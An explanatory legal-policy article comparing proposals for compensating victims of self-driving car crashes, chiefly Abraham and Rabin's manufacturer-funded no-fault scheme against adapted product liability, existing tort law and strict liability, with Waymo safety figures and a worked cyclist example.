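# Who should pay when an automated vehicle crashes: the Abraham–Rabin no-fault fund and its rivals

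## What did Abraham and Rabin propose, and why?

Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility (MER) is a proposed American scheme for compensating people hurt in crashes with self-driving vehicles. The law professors Kenneth S. Abraham and Robert L. Rabin set it out in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). Instead of suing, injured people would be paid from a federal fund financed by the vehicles' manufacturers. They would not have to prove that a driver was careless or that the vehicle had a defect.

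Abraham teaches at the University of Virginia and has written about insurance law for four decades. UConn School of Law's *A Festschrift in honor of Professor Kenneth S. Abraham* (2026) marked the fortieth anniversary of his first book. Rabin has taught at Stanford since 1970 and advised on the 1998 restatement of American product liability law. He and Abraham propose removing self-driving cars from that body of law.

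The scheme covers only highly automated vehicles, meaning Levels 4 and 5 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Neither level needs a human to take over, but a Level 4 vehicle drives itself only under set conditions, while a Level 5 vehicle can drive itself wherever and whenever a human could. Abraham and Rabin call everything below Level 4 a conventional vehicle, even a car that steers itself while a driver is ready to take over.

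### The law as it stands

When one driver injures another in the United States, the victim usually claims negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. If the victim shows that the driver was careless, the driver's insurer pays. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets people sue for wrongful injury, and it suits a world in which people do the driving. Abraham and Rabin cite a federal estimate that links 94% of crashes to human choice or error.

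If the car was defective, the victim can use product liability law, which makes sellers pay for harm caused by defective products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, lists three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, such as a single cracked brake line. Liability for it is strict, meaning the maker pays however careful it was. A warning defect is a missing or inadequate instruction. A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, so every car of the model has it.

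Design defects are the difficult case. The Restatement requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided or reduced the harm. The court then applies the risk-utility test, weighing the risks of the actual design against its benefits and the cost of changing it. Under an older test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but Clune reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (2024) that about half the states have dropped or restricted that test. In practice, design claims tend to become disputes between engineers hired by the two sides.

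A no-fault scheme compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. About a dozen states use one for ordinary car crashes (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). In those states, each driver's own policy pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and in exchange victims can sue the other driver only if their losses pass a threshold. Florida, for example, requires at least $10,000 of this cover. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Florida had not repealed its system, although some law firms' websites have announced that it did.

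MER is modeled on workers' compensation, which is older and goes much further. American states began adopting it about a century ago to replace injured workers' lawsuits, as industrial injuries strained the courts. Employers would pay for every injury at work, whether or not they were at fault, and workers would give up the right to sue for more. The Supreme Court upheld New York's version in 1917, reasoning that the worker lost the chance of a larger award but gained "moderate compensation in all cases of injury", and gained it quickly. Abraham and Rabin think this bargain has lasted well, and they want carmakers and the public to strike a similar one.

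### Why proving a defect becomes the problem

Abraham and Rabin accept that the categories of product liability can, at least in principle, extend to a car that drives itself. They object to the cost of extending them and doubt that the resulting answers would be meaningful.

When a car has a badly placed petrol tank, the victim's engineer can point to a better-placed one. But if an automated car fails to detect a cyclist because of the sky and the sun behind him, the victim would have to show that another feasible version of the software would have detected him in that light without making the car worse at something else.

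Abraham and Rabin expect such proof to grow harder for several reasons. Software will become largely uniform across the industry, leaving few rival designs for comparison. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error on data from the road, will keep changing the driving instructions, so the design will not stay fixed. Trade secrecy may cover the relevant parts of the design. Courts have mostly settled disputes over what was technically possible at the time of sale for older products, but those disputes would start again for automated vehicles.

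The consumer expectations test is of little help. California's highest court reserves it for cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be, and nobody has everyday experience of an object-detection algorithm. Warning-defect claims disappear too, since a Level 4 or 5 car never asks a human to take over. Most cases therefore have to be argued as design-defect claims.

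Abraham and Rabin concede in a footnote to their 2019 article that recordings from driverless cars could sometimes help to identify the cause of a crash. In a later interview, Stanford Law School's *Fully Autonomous Vehicles Hit the Streets*, Rabin said that assigning liability would become more difficult. The two positions are compatible, because a log may show that the car detected a cyclist half a second too late, but it will not show that a reasonable design would have detected him sooner.

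Abraham and Rabin argue that software cases will be expensive and will become indeterminate. The first claim is very likely true. The second is a forecast, and they had almost no driverless-car verdicts to test it on. Their cost figures come from ordinary car cases. A RAND study from the 1980s found that lawyers on both sides took 45 cents of every dollar spent, but by another RAND estimate, also in their footnotes, a true no-fault system would cut transaction costs only from 33% to 26%. The saving could well be larger where the alternative is a trial about machine learning, but nobody had measured it. Mark Geistfeld, who would adapt the defect standard, and Bryant Walker Smith, who defends existing law, both think the courts can handle these cases.

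### Why the manufacturer should pay

Without a defect requirement, either the manufacturer or the owner's insurer could pay, as the insurer does in today's no-fault states. Abraham and Rabin prefer the manufacturer, on the principle of enterprise liability. Ellen Bublick, reviewing their article for Jotwell, quotes a standard definition of that principle: a business can spread the cost of accidents better than the victims can, and it is usually better placed to prevent accidents.

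Prevention matters more here. The occupants of a driverless car control only whether they get in. Charging them for insurance might encourage safer cars, but only if they compared premiums before buying and manufacturers noticed why sales had changed. Billing manufacturers directly would encourage safer cars without depending on either step.

The manufacturer would also pay for crashes that nobody yet knows how to avoid, which Abraham and Rabin count as an advantage. If two cars exchange warnings by radio and one car's system fails, the maker of the other car would still pay for injuries to its own passengers, even though its system worked. This gives that maker a reason to build a car that can cope with other cars' failures. Product liability gives it much less reason, because a court would ask only whether its own design was defective. And since the price of the car would include the cost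 of injuries, buyers would pay closer to the true cost of putting another car on the road.

### How the fund would work

Congress would have to create MER by a statute that overrides conflicting state law. Carmakers sell the same vehicle in every state, and Abraham and Rabin think unpredictable differences between states trouble manufacturers about as much as the size of the awards does.

The scheme would start when 25% of all registered vehicles are at Level 4 or 5. Until then, existing tort law would apply to everyone. Abraham and Rabin call the figure a placeholder. They want some delay because early crashes will raise problems that no one can foresee, and because it would be awkward to put a handful of vehicles under special rules while conventional cars cause nearly all the injuries. The wait could be long, since one forecast they cite for the adoption of high-level automation by 2045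 ranges from 24.8% to 87.2%.

Once the scheme is running, an injury qualifies if it "arises out of the operation" of a highly automated vehicle. The injured person does not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The scheme covers passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and other bystanders. If two automated vehicles together injure a bystander, the bystander chooses which manufacturer to claim against, and that manufacturer cannot recover a share from the other.

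Under this test, a pedestrian who steps directly in front of a car, or a cyclist who rides into the back of one as it brakes properly, would still get nothing, though Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare. The fund would also refuse to pay for injuries that result from the owner's negligence, such as failing to install a software update, but it would have to prove the negligence. It would not cover property damage.

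MER would be the exclusive remedy, so a person covered by the fund could not also sue the carmaker. This would hold even for conventional failures, such as brakes that give out or a fuel system that catches fire. Abraham and Rabin include these failures because a failed brake and the software that should have compensated for it may both have caused the crash, and lawyers would otherwise fight over whether the claim belonged in the fund or in court. Parts suppliers would also be immune from suit, and the carmaker would recover from them through its contracts.

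There are three exceptions:

- Victims could still sue for punitive damages, which punish outrageous conduct, wherever state law allows them.
- They could sue outsiders who caused the crash, such as a hacker, a vandal who drops something from a bridge, or an authority responsible for a badly designed road.
- If the owner modified the vehicle and the modification caused the crash, MER would not apply.

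Manufacturers would finance the fund. At first each would pay according to its market share, because there would not be enough claims data to support a better method. Later the fund would move to experience rating, charging each company according to how often its own vehicles led to payments and how large the payments were. The safety argument depends heavily on this second stage, because a company that pays by market share gains little by making its cars safer than a rival's. In *The Future Is Almost Here* (2019), a reply to the law professor Ryan Calo, Abraham and Rabin add that the charge need not fall on traditional carmakers and could fall on Google or Uber if either turns out to be the dominant maker of these vehicles.

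An injured person would send the claim to the vehicle owner's insurer, since owners would still need insurance against theft, fire and their own bad maintenance. The insurer would pass the claim to the fund and earn a commission, much as private insurers now process claims for federal flood insurance. The fund would be a small agency, most likely inside the Department of Transportation, according to *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (Bloomberg Law, 2018), Abraham and Rabin's summary of their draft. A claimant who disagreed with the fund's decision would go to an administrative judge. Each state would have one, who would decide on the documents where possible. A federal court could overturn the judge only for an arbitrary ruling or an error of law.

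### What an injured cyclist would get

In a hypothetical crash, a Level 4 car driving itself at dusk misreads a cyclist and hits her. She has $300,000 in medical bills, will lose $1.6 million in wages, and is permanently injured.

She has to show that the car's operation injured her, which is easy on these facts. She does not need to find out why the software failed. The benefit levels are working assumptions, which Abraham and Rabin say can be adjusted.

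| Loss | Most the fund would pay | Her loss | Her payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs | No limit, less small co-payments | $300,000 | Nearly all of it |
| Lost wages | $1 million, indexed for inflation | $1.6 million | $1 million |
| Lasting injury, including pain and suffering | $500,000, by a fixed schedule | Permanent injury | Up to $500,000 |

The co-payments would be small. Abraham and Rabin suggest, for example, $25 for a visit to a doctor and at most 10% of a hospital bill, with a ceiling of perhaps $1,000. If her health insurer had already paid the hospital, it could reclaim the money from her MER award. She would receive her lost wages in instalments. Had she died, her heirs would have received up to $1 million, depending on their ages and their relationship to her. MER would not cover the damage to her bicycle.

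She is still $600,000 short on wages, and because MER is exclusive, she cannot sue the carmaker for the difference. In court she could have claimed the whole $1.6 million if she could prove a defect.

Abraham and Rabin know that the cap hurts people like the cyclist, but they defend it because buyers would pay for the fund through the price of their cars, whatever they earn. A higher wage limit would make people on low incomes pay more to insure the salaries of people on high ones. Abraham and Rabin instead propose optional extra cover, perhaps up to $10 million, that buyers could add when they buy the car. It would also protect anyone the car injured, so whether the cyclist receives her last $600,000 may depend on whether the car's buyer added it. People without an automated vehicle might be able to buy extra cover from the fund, but few cyclists seem likely to do so.

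### People in conventional vehicles

The cyclist is an easy case for MER, but the driver of a conventional car is a harder one, and there would be many such drivers. If 25% of vehicles were highly automated and vehicles met at random, both cars would be automated in 6.25% of two-car crashes (0.25 × 0.25), and only one would be in 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). Mixed crashes would therefore be six times as common as purely automated ones when the scheme began, and would remain more common until two thirds of all vehicles were automated.

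The calculation assumes that traffic is random, but driverless taxis may cover far more miles than private cars and cluster in cities, and automated vehicles should crash less often. It also leaves out pedestrians, cyclists and single-car crashes. Unless those effects are very large, mixed crashes will dominate for years.

Abraham and Rabin lay out three options for the people in the conventional car. One is to keep their present right to sue. They would then have to prove at trial that the automated vehicle was defective, and MER is meant to prevent that kind of trial.

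Another option is to let conventional drivers claim from the fund. Carmakers would then have a reason to build vehicles that avoid bad human drivers, but they would also pay for some crashes caused by drunk drivers. Abraham and Rabin call this a powerful concern and suggest refusing claims where the human drove with egregious negligence and the automated vehicle played a minimal part. They are less troubled that conventional drivers would have paid nothing towards the fund, since pedestrians would have paid nothing either. If buyers of automated vehicles resented the cost, a temporary tax credit could reduce it.

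The remaining option is to make owners of conventional cars buy their own no-fault insurance, with the same benefits as MER. These owners would pay for their own protection, and carmakers would escape the cost of some crashes their technology helped cause. Some owners would not buy the insurance. In 2015, 13% of American drivers had no liability cover, although state laws required it.

In the published article, Abraham and Rabin weigh these options without choosing one. In the earlier Bloomberg Law summary, they prefer either of the other two to keeping the lawsuit, but do not say which. They are firmer about passengers in the automated vehicle, who would claim from the fund and ideally lose the right to sue a careless human driver. If Congress were unwilling to remove that right, passengers could sue for whatever losses the fund had not covered.

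The choice left open determines who pays a large part of the bill. If vehicles meet at random, six out of every seven two-car crashes involving an automated vehicle would also involve a conventional one. If the fund covered people in those conventional cars, manufacturers would pay for their injuries from the first day. Under compulsory no-fault insurance, the owners of the older cars would bear that cost.

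## Can product liability law be adapted instead?

Abraham and Rabin expect victims to lack evidence of what a better design would have done. But Mark Geistfeld, who teaches tort law at New York University, thinks driverless cars will produce better evidence about driving than courts have ever had. In a 2017 article, he argued that doctrines most states already follow can decide these cases, provided courts look at the whole fleet's record instead of the single crash.

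### Judging the fleet

When a human driver hits someone, a court asks what that person did in the few seconds before the crash. Cars that run the same software in effect share one driver. If engineers change how the software reacts to a faint shape at dusk, every car in the fleet reacts differently. A more cautious setting might have saved one cyclist, but it might also make cars brake for shadows and get hit from behind. A single crash is therefore weak evidence of whether the setting was reasonable, and the fleet's crash total is better evidence because it reflects both the crashes the setting causes and those it prevents.

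Under Geistfeld's proposed rule, a manufacturer meets its duty to design reasonably safe software if testing before sale shows that the fleet performs at least twice as safely as conventional vehicles. The manufacturer must also warn buyers that a car in perfect working order will still sometimes crash. Geistfeld wants the warning to include the yearly premium for insuring the car. Insurers could calculate the premium from the fleet's record, since the owner no longer does the driving. Pankey points out in *Where Tech Meets Tort* (2023) that it would also help buyers compare the safety of different cars.

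A manufacturer that passed the test and gave the warning would owe nothing when a fully working system caused a crash. Other claims would survive:

| What went wrong | What the manufacturer would face |
|---|---|
| The hardware failed | Strict liability |
| A programming error made the operating system malfunction | Strict liability |
| A hacker made the operating system malfunction | Strict liability, subject to a caveat |
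| The design was not reasonably safe, or the warnings about safe use were inadequate | An ordinary product liability claim |
| The design did not treat bystanders and the car's users equally | A negligence claim |
| The manufacturer broke a federal safety rule | A negligence claim, with the breach as proof |

Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. If a car misidentifies a cyclist at dusk and hits them, the victim will blame a programming error, for which the manufacturer is strictly liable. The manufacturer will answer that the system was working and that it had warned of this kind of crash. Geistfeld thinks an adequate warning defeats the malfunction claim. But software that learned its behavior from data may contain no faulty line of code, so engineers for the two sides could still argue at length over whether the system malfunctioned.

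Geistfeld would have the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, write the testing and disclosure duties into two rules. Pankey counts a third, which would require manufacturers to update the software after sale when problems appear. A manufacturer that followed the testing and disclosure rules would also meet its tort duties in most states, and the federal rules would override conflicting claims in the rest. Manufacturers would get the national uniformity that Abraham and Rabin want, and most of state tort law would stay in place.

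NHTSA has to act first, however, and Pankey doubted that it would soon. Its main step by then was a March 2022 rule that adapted existing crash-protection standards to vehicles without steering wheels. Until the agency writes the rules, the benchmark is one scholar's reading of state law, which a court in any state could reject.

### Is twice as safe good enough?

Abraham and Rabin object that Geistfeld's benchmark is too easy to meet, because it compares a new design with an obsolete one. In an ordinary design-defect case, the court compares the product with a feasible better version. Suppose conventional cars would have 100 crashes on a given set of trips. An automated car that prevents 50 of them meets Geistfeld's benchmark. If a feasible design would have prevented 85, the victims of the 35 additional crashes the manufacturer could have avoided still have no design-defect claim.

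The benchmark is easier to defend as a transitional standard. While people drive most of the cars on the road, an automated car will usually replace one with a human driver, and keeping it off the market until it is five times as safe would lead to more deaths in the meantime. This is a good argument for the early years, but MER would not yet apply then anyway. It would also be hard to decide when the transition is over, because a manufacturer that can pass only the easy test will always want more time.

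The transition may already be ending for driverless taxis. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Reduction against human drivers | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | About 19 |
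| Any injury | 82% | About 5.6 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | About 13 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | About 7 |

The results vary by city. The reduction in injury crashes is smallest in Los Angeles, at 65%, but even there the fleet is nearly three times as safe as human drivers by this measure.

Waymo does this analysis itself, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require and outsiders can check. It counts every crash in which its car made contact while in traffic, regardless of fault. Waymo adjusts the human injury figures upward because NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes is still about 74%. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison is of limited use for a car bought for long trips.

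Waymo's fleet easily meets Geistfeld's benchmark, but its record also strengthens the objection. Waymo had about 180 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. A rival that only just passed the test would have had about 510. Its design would count as reasonably safe even though a system already on the road had about 330 fewer injury crashes. The rival might not have been able to match Waymo at a reasonable cost, but Geistfeld's test would not require a court to consider whether it could.

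Waymo gathered these figures after putting its cars into service, whereas Geistfeld wants the proof before sale. That would be difficult because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers have about 0.21 per million miles on these streets. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was below half that, or 0.105, a manufacturer would need about 28.5 million test miles without a serious crash (3 ÷ 0.105, by a standard statistical rule of thumb). A small company would probably have to rely on minor crashes or simulation. Geistfeld would let NHTSA decide how many miles to require and on what roads.

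Families for Safe Streets, founded by people whose relatives had been killed or seriously injured in traffic, wants automated vehicles to be ten times safer than human drivers on average and never less safe in any of the conditions they are built for, according to the proposal in Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026). Waymo's fleet would meet the tenfold average for serious injuries but miss it for injuries overall. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* explains that if regulators tolerate too many crashes, automated cars will cause some that would not otherwise have happened, but if they tolerate too few, human drivers will keep causing crashes that automated cars would have avoided.

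The second half of the campaigners' rule deals with a weakness of any average, which can hide who is harmed. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a hypothetical in which automation cuts annual American road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Judged on deaths alone, that fleet is four times as safe as human drivers and would pass Geistfeld's test. His duty to treat bystanders and users equally might rule out such an extreme case, but it is less clear that it would rule out a design that protects pedestrians well and cyclists badly, since both are bystanders.

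### A larger share of a smaller total

Bryant Walker Smith, who teaches law and engineering at the University of South Carolina, thinks the existing law needs less change. When Smith (2017) wrote *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, crashes killed some 35,000 Americans a year and injured nearly four million, and victims mostly claimed against careless drivers. Smith expects the industry to bear "a bigger slice of a smaller pie", because more of the remaining claims will be against manufacturers as software takes over the driving, but there should be far fewer crashes to claim for.

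Suppose, for illustration, that crashes cost 100 units today and manufacturers pay 5 of them. If automation cuts the total to 20 and manufacturers bear 60%, they pay 12, more than double what they pay now, while everyone else's costs fall from 95 to 8. With a 60% share, manufacturers would pay less than they do now only if total costs fell by more than about 92%, to below 8.3. Waymo's reductions of 82% for all injury crashes and 95% for serious ones fall on either side of that threshold, but they measure the number of crashes, not their cost.

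Smith does not think higher liability costs would keep automated cars off the market. He expects the industry's costs to be large, "but not extraordinarily so", on assumptions he considers conservative. A manufacturer that can predict its costs can add them to the price. He worries more about how buyers would respond, because an automated car could cost more to buy but less to insure, and many people would notice only the purchase price. Separately, a company that cannot predict its liability may delay its product or overprice it.

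His suggested remedy is to sell rides instead of cars. Passengers would avoid the upfront cost, and the company could adjust its fares as claims came in. Waymo does this and has covered its 271 million miles without waiting for a liability statute like MER. That is decent evidence that companies can deploy these vehicles before the liability question is solved, though it is weaker evidence about smaller companies, which lack Alphabet's money.

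Smith concludes only that current law is "probably compatible" with automated driving. He calls his numbers order-of-magnitude estimates, and many of them assume that every trip is automated, an assumption he calls "pure fantasy". Brookings' *Products Liability and Driverless Cars* similarly finds existing tort and contract law well equipped to handle driverless cars, with a few narrow exceptions. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, called a state bill on the subject premature in testimony titled *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles*.

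Smith says that moving from suing drivers to suing manufacturers improves compensation for victims only if it lets them recover more of their costs. States require drivers to carry little liability insurance, so a badly hurt person who wins against a careless driver may still not collect the full loss. A large manufacturer can pay in full, but the victim has to win first, and a design defect is much harder to prove than a driver's carelessness.

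### Are defects too costly to prove?

Bryan Casey, then a lecturer at Stanford Law School, argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019) that legal scholars have exaggerated the difficulty of proving fault. He points out that a victim does not have to find the faulty line of code, because a court can infer carelessness from the circumstances of an accident under an old negligence rule, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). Automated vehicles also keep detailed records, which would give a court much more evidence than it has after an ordinary crash.

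Casey's main example is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour, then returned to its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the space it was leaving. In their report, police blamed Nilsson for passing when it was unsafe. He sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. The company settled in 2018, so no court ruled on the theory.

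A design-defect claim requires proof that a better design was feasible, and even the recordings that Abraham and Rabin concede could help would not provide it. The victim could instead bring a negligence claim, as Nilsson did, and argue that the car did something a careful driver would not have done. That argument should work well if the car swerved into an occupied lane, but less well if it reacted about as fast as a careful person would have and a better machine would have stopped in time. MER would pay in both cases.

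Casey's approach also conflicts with Geistfeld's. Geistfeld would judge a working system by its fleet data, whatever happened in the particular crash, so clear evidence that the car drove badly might not help the victim. Casey rejects a blanket "safe harbor", or immunity, for vehicles that reach a safety threshold. A good driving record does not excuse a human driver who runs someone over, and a victim could reasonably ask why it should excuse a manufacturer. The best reply is that the manufacturer chose one setting for thousands of cars rather than deciding how to drive in each situation, and changing that setting to prevent this crash might have caused others.

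The courts have not yet settled much of this. In August 2025, a federal jury in Florida found Tesla partly responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using the company's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, killed a young woman and badly injured her companion. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The verdict shows that jurors can decide a case about driving software and that victims can win one. But Autopilot requires an attentive driver, so part of the dispute was how to divide responsibility between the driver and Tesla, a question that mostly disappears at Level 4.

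The verdict also came more than six years after the crash. Lawyers will finance a long lawsuit over a death, but a $30,000 claim for a broken wrist would not cover the engineers' fees. Abraham and Rabin's complaint about cost is therefore most convincing for modest injuries. Casey's method could help those victims too, if manufacturers handed over their records early and courts drew the inference without a long dispute between experts.

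The American Law Institute, which wrote the Restatement, is also working from existing law. In October 2024, it approved a project on harm caused by AI and put Geistfeld in charge (*ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The principles are to be "grounded in existing common-law tort doctrines" (project page, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). The institute scheduled a meeting for June 26, 2026, for advisers to discuss a draft. Geistfeld explained that he was writing principles instead of a restatement because there was "not yet a sufficient body of caselaw" to restate (quoted in The ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). His appointment gives adaptation an influential advocate, but it does not show that courts will adopt his benchmark.

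### What the injured cyclist could recover

Under Geistfeld's approach, the cyclist hit at dusk would probably lose a design claim if the fleet had passed its tests and the manufacturer had disclosed the premium. The warning would have gone to the car's buyer, and the cyclist would never have seen it. She could still base a claim on a malfunction, a broken federal rule or a design that gave too little weight to people outside the car. If she found none of these, she would have to rely on whatever insurance was available to pay her hospital bills, even if the fleet was as safe as Waymo's and injured far fewer cyclists overall.

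She could sue under existing law, which Smith would largely keep, for her full $1.9 million in medical costs and lost wages, plus pain and suffering. The car's records might show that it failed to react when a careful driver would have braked. If she failed to persuade the jury, she would get nothing from the manufacturer.

Even if she won, she might keep less than MER would pay, which is up to about $1.8 million for all her losses. If her lawyer took a third of the award, a common arrangement, she would keep about $1.27 million of the $1.9 million. To keep more than MER's maximum, she would need the jury to add more than $800,000 for pain and suffering.

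## Would strict liability in the courts be enough?

The cyclist would struggle to prove in court that the car was defective. Judges could remove that difficulty without a federal fund by making the manufacturer pay whether or not there was a defect. David Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor, proposed such a rule in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), five years before MER. He would apply it to far fewer crashes than Abraham and Rabin suggest.

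### A machine that acts for nobody

Vladeck starts from the law of agency, which holds one person (the principal) liable for what another (the agent) does on their behalf. An employer pays when a delivery driver hits someone on the way to a customer. If the driver abandons the route for a personal errand, the employer is usually not liable, because the driver is no longer doing the employer's work.

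Most machines are tools in this scheme. A surgical robot carries out decisions that people built into it, so those people are responsible for what it does. Vladeck contrasts it with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of its spaceship's crew. If HAL's makers told it never to harm anyone and it taught itself to disobey, it resembles the driver on the private errand. The makers can argue that HAL was not acting for them, and the victims' families cannot sue HAL because a computer is not a legal person. A driverless car raises a milder version of this problem when it does something its engineers neither foresaw nor wanted.

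This is a bigger problem for agency law than for the law on cars. A carmaker is liable for a defective car because it sold the car, so courts don't have to decide whether the car was acting on the company's behalf. Legislators can also close the gap directly. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has stopped companies from arguing that the AI system, and not the company, caused the harm, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*. But victims must still prove a defect, and the difficulty of doing so is the stronger part of Vladeck's case.

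### Which crashes would qualify

Vladeck leaves most crashes to ordinary product liability. He tests this approach on a 1957 case in which Mrs. Arnold hurried into Canal Street in New Orleans without looking and a car hit her. The Louisiana court excused the driver because a human being "is not a mechanical robot". Vladeck replaces the driver with software and varies the facts.

| What happened | Which law applies | Would the victim win? |
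|---|---|---|
| Comparable cars can stop within 12 feet. This one detected her at 15 feet and still hit her. | Product liability | Probably |
| Comparable cars need 15 feet. This one detected her at 12. | Product liability | Doubtful: she would need an engineer and probably an economist to show that a better design was worth its cost |
| A sensor did not meet the maker's own specification and failed. | Product liability | Yes, if the failure helped cause the crash |
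| Many cars of one model fail in the same way, and nobody can find the cause. | Product liability | Probably, because a court can infer a defect |
| The car acts against its programming in a rare failure that nobody can trace to a defect. | Strict liability | Yes |

Toyota's experience supports inferring a defect from repeated failures. The company received more than 60,000 complaints that its cars had accelerated by themselves. Engineers could not isolate a cause, but in 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over one crash, and Toyota then moved to settle about 400 injury cases.

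To illustrate the case for strict liability, Vladeck imagines a car programmed to avoid hitting a person at all costs, even if that means steering into a brick wall, a crash its passengers would survive. Instead, the car brakes gently and hits Mrs. Arnold. He concedes that every crash may turn out to have a plausible defect behind it.

Abraham and Rabin describe his proposal as strict liability for every injury involving a highly automated vehicle, but he confines the rule to "this select group of cases". They also credit him with moving in the right direction, toward MER, though his rule would keep most of the design-defect trials that MER is meant to end.

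Vladeck's reasons for strict liability would justify a wider rule than the one he proposes. He expects driverless cars to be safer than the cars they replace, so he does not rely on unusual danger, a traditional ground for strict liability. He argues instead that people hurt through no fault of their own should not bear the loss, and that manufacturers can spread it through their prices. Strict liability would also save the cost of searching for a fault that nobody can find, and a predictable bill should discourage innovation less than an unpredictable one. These reasons apply equally to a careful pedestrian hit by a car because its cameras work badly in low sun. Her trial would need at least as many experts as one over an unexplained crash, yet Vladeck would still make her prove a defect.

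### The cyclist's claim

Under Vladeck's rule, the cyclist hit at dusk would first need to know what kind of failure injured her. If the car's records showed that a sensor was faulty, she could win under existing law. If the camera could not pick her out against the sky, the crash would still have an explanation, so she would have to prove that a better design was feasible. Strict liability would help her if, for example, the car had recognized her correctly but driven on for no reason anyone could discover. She could then recover all her losses, including pain and suffering.

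Her case could easily fall between these categories, and the dispute over what counts as a malfunction would return in a new form. If the software misclassified her as a shadow and nobody could explain why, her lawyer would call the error inexplicable, and the manufacturer would call it an occasional mistake by a reasonable design. Vladeck does not say who would have to prove that a crash was inexplicable.

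Better records might even make the victim worse off. Vladeck expects the car's data to reveal a lot about what causes crashes. When the data explain a crash, strict liability no longer applies, and the victim may again have to prove a design defect.

### Sharing the bill among the companies

Where strict liability applies, Vladeck would spread it across the companies that built the car. He worries that a carmaker that paid alone could not recover anything from the supplier of a sensor or the driving software, because the carmaker would have to prove that the part was defective, which nobody can do in these crashes. Suppliers would then have less reason to improve their parts.

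Vladeck therefore adapts the doctrine of common enterprise liability, which the Federal Trade Commission uses against groups of related companies that commit fraud. Each company in the group is jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. Vladeck would extend this to independent companies that contribute to the same car, even when none of them has done anything wrong.

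Abraham and Rabin think he worries too much about tracing the cause to one company. A carmaker can estimate the risk from each part in advance and deal with it in the supply contract, through a lower price or a promise of reimbursement. For example, a supplier that agrees to pay 20% of every claim owes the money even if nobody finds the cause. This is a good answer for the companies, but the contract does not help a victim whose carmaker has gone bankrupt. Joint liability would let her collect from the supplier, while under MER she would claim from the fund.

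| | Vladeck's strict liability | MER |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The carmaker and its suppliers, each liable for the whole sum | Carmakers, through the federal fund |
| What someone must establish | The car caused the injury, and no defect can reasonably explain the crash | The injury arose out of the car's operation |
| Damages | Ordinary court damages, with no fixed schedule | Medical costs, with limits on wages and on pain and suffering |
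| Who decides | A court | The fund, then an administrative judge |

Vladeck also considers making the car itself liable. The law would treat it as a legal person, like a corporation, and require it to carry insurance. The manufacturer, suppliers and buyer might all contribute to the premium, and a kill switch could disable the car if the policy lapsed. Legal personhood seems unnecessary, because the victim would collect from the insurer anyway. Compulsory insurance on the vehicle would have the same effect, and Great Britain has already legislated for a version of it.

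Vladeck rejects no-fault in a brief footnote because the American car-insurance schemes of the 1970s and 1980s did not cut costs as expected. Abraham and Rabin reply that those schemes bore little resemblance to MER and dealt with crashes caused by drivers. Their reply is fair, though it does not show that MER would be cheap. Vladeck also seems to object mainly to closing the courts. In another footnote, he compares his own proposal to the federal fund for children injured by vaccines, which pays without proof of fault but lets families sue if they find its offer inadequate.

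### Charging carmakers for every crash

Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would extend strict liability to cars that people drive. In a 2019 article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he proposed that carmakers pay for crashes involving any new vehicle they sell, whether a person or software is driving. The victim would have to show only that the loss arose out of the vehicle's use. Compensation would probably cover medical bills, lost income and property damage, but not pain and suffering.

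He argues that drivers and carmakers are poorly deterred because much of the cost of crashes now falls on health insurers, disability insurers and taxpayers. A health insurer does not charge customers more for speeding, so neither the driver nor the carmaker faces the full cost of a dangerous car driven badly. Motor insurers could match premiums to driving more closely, because devices in the car can record how hard a customer brakes and how far he drives. But their policies cover only a fraction of the harm, so they have little reason to make full use of the data.

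Under Logue's plan, the carmaker would initially bear the whole economic cost of crashes. It would gain from adding any safety feature that cost less than the crashes it prevented, and it would no longer have to guess what a jury might think reasonable. It would also have reason to pass some of the risk to motor insurers by contract, since they are better placed to reward careful driving. Carmakers might lease cars instead of selling them, so they could take a car back from a driver who became uninsurable.

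The plan would also make automated cars cheaper relative to conventional ones. Suppose a conventional car causes $10,000 of economic losses over its lifetime, of which its owner's motor insurance pays $4,000, and an automated car causes $2,000. If MER charged the automated car for its losses and left the conventional car under the current insurance system, the automated car would have a $2,000 advantage. Under Logue's plan, the advantage would be $8,000, because the conventional car would also be charged for all its losses.

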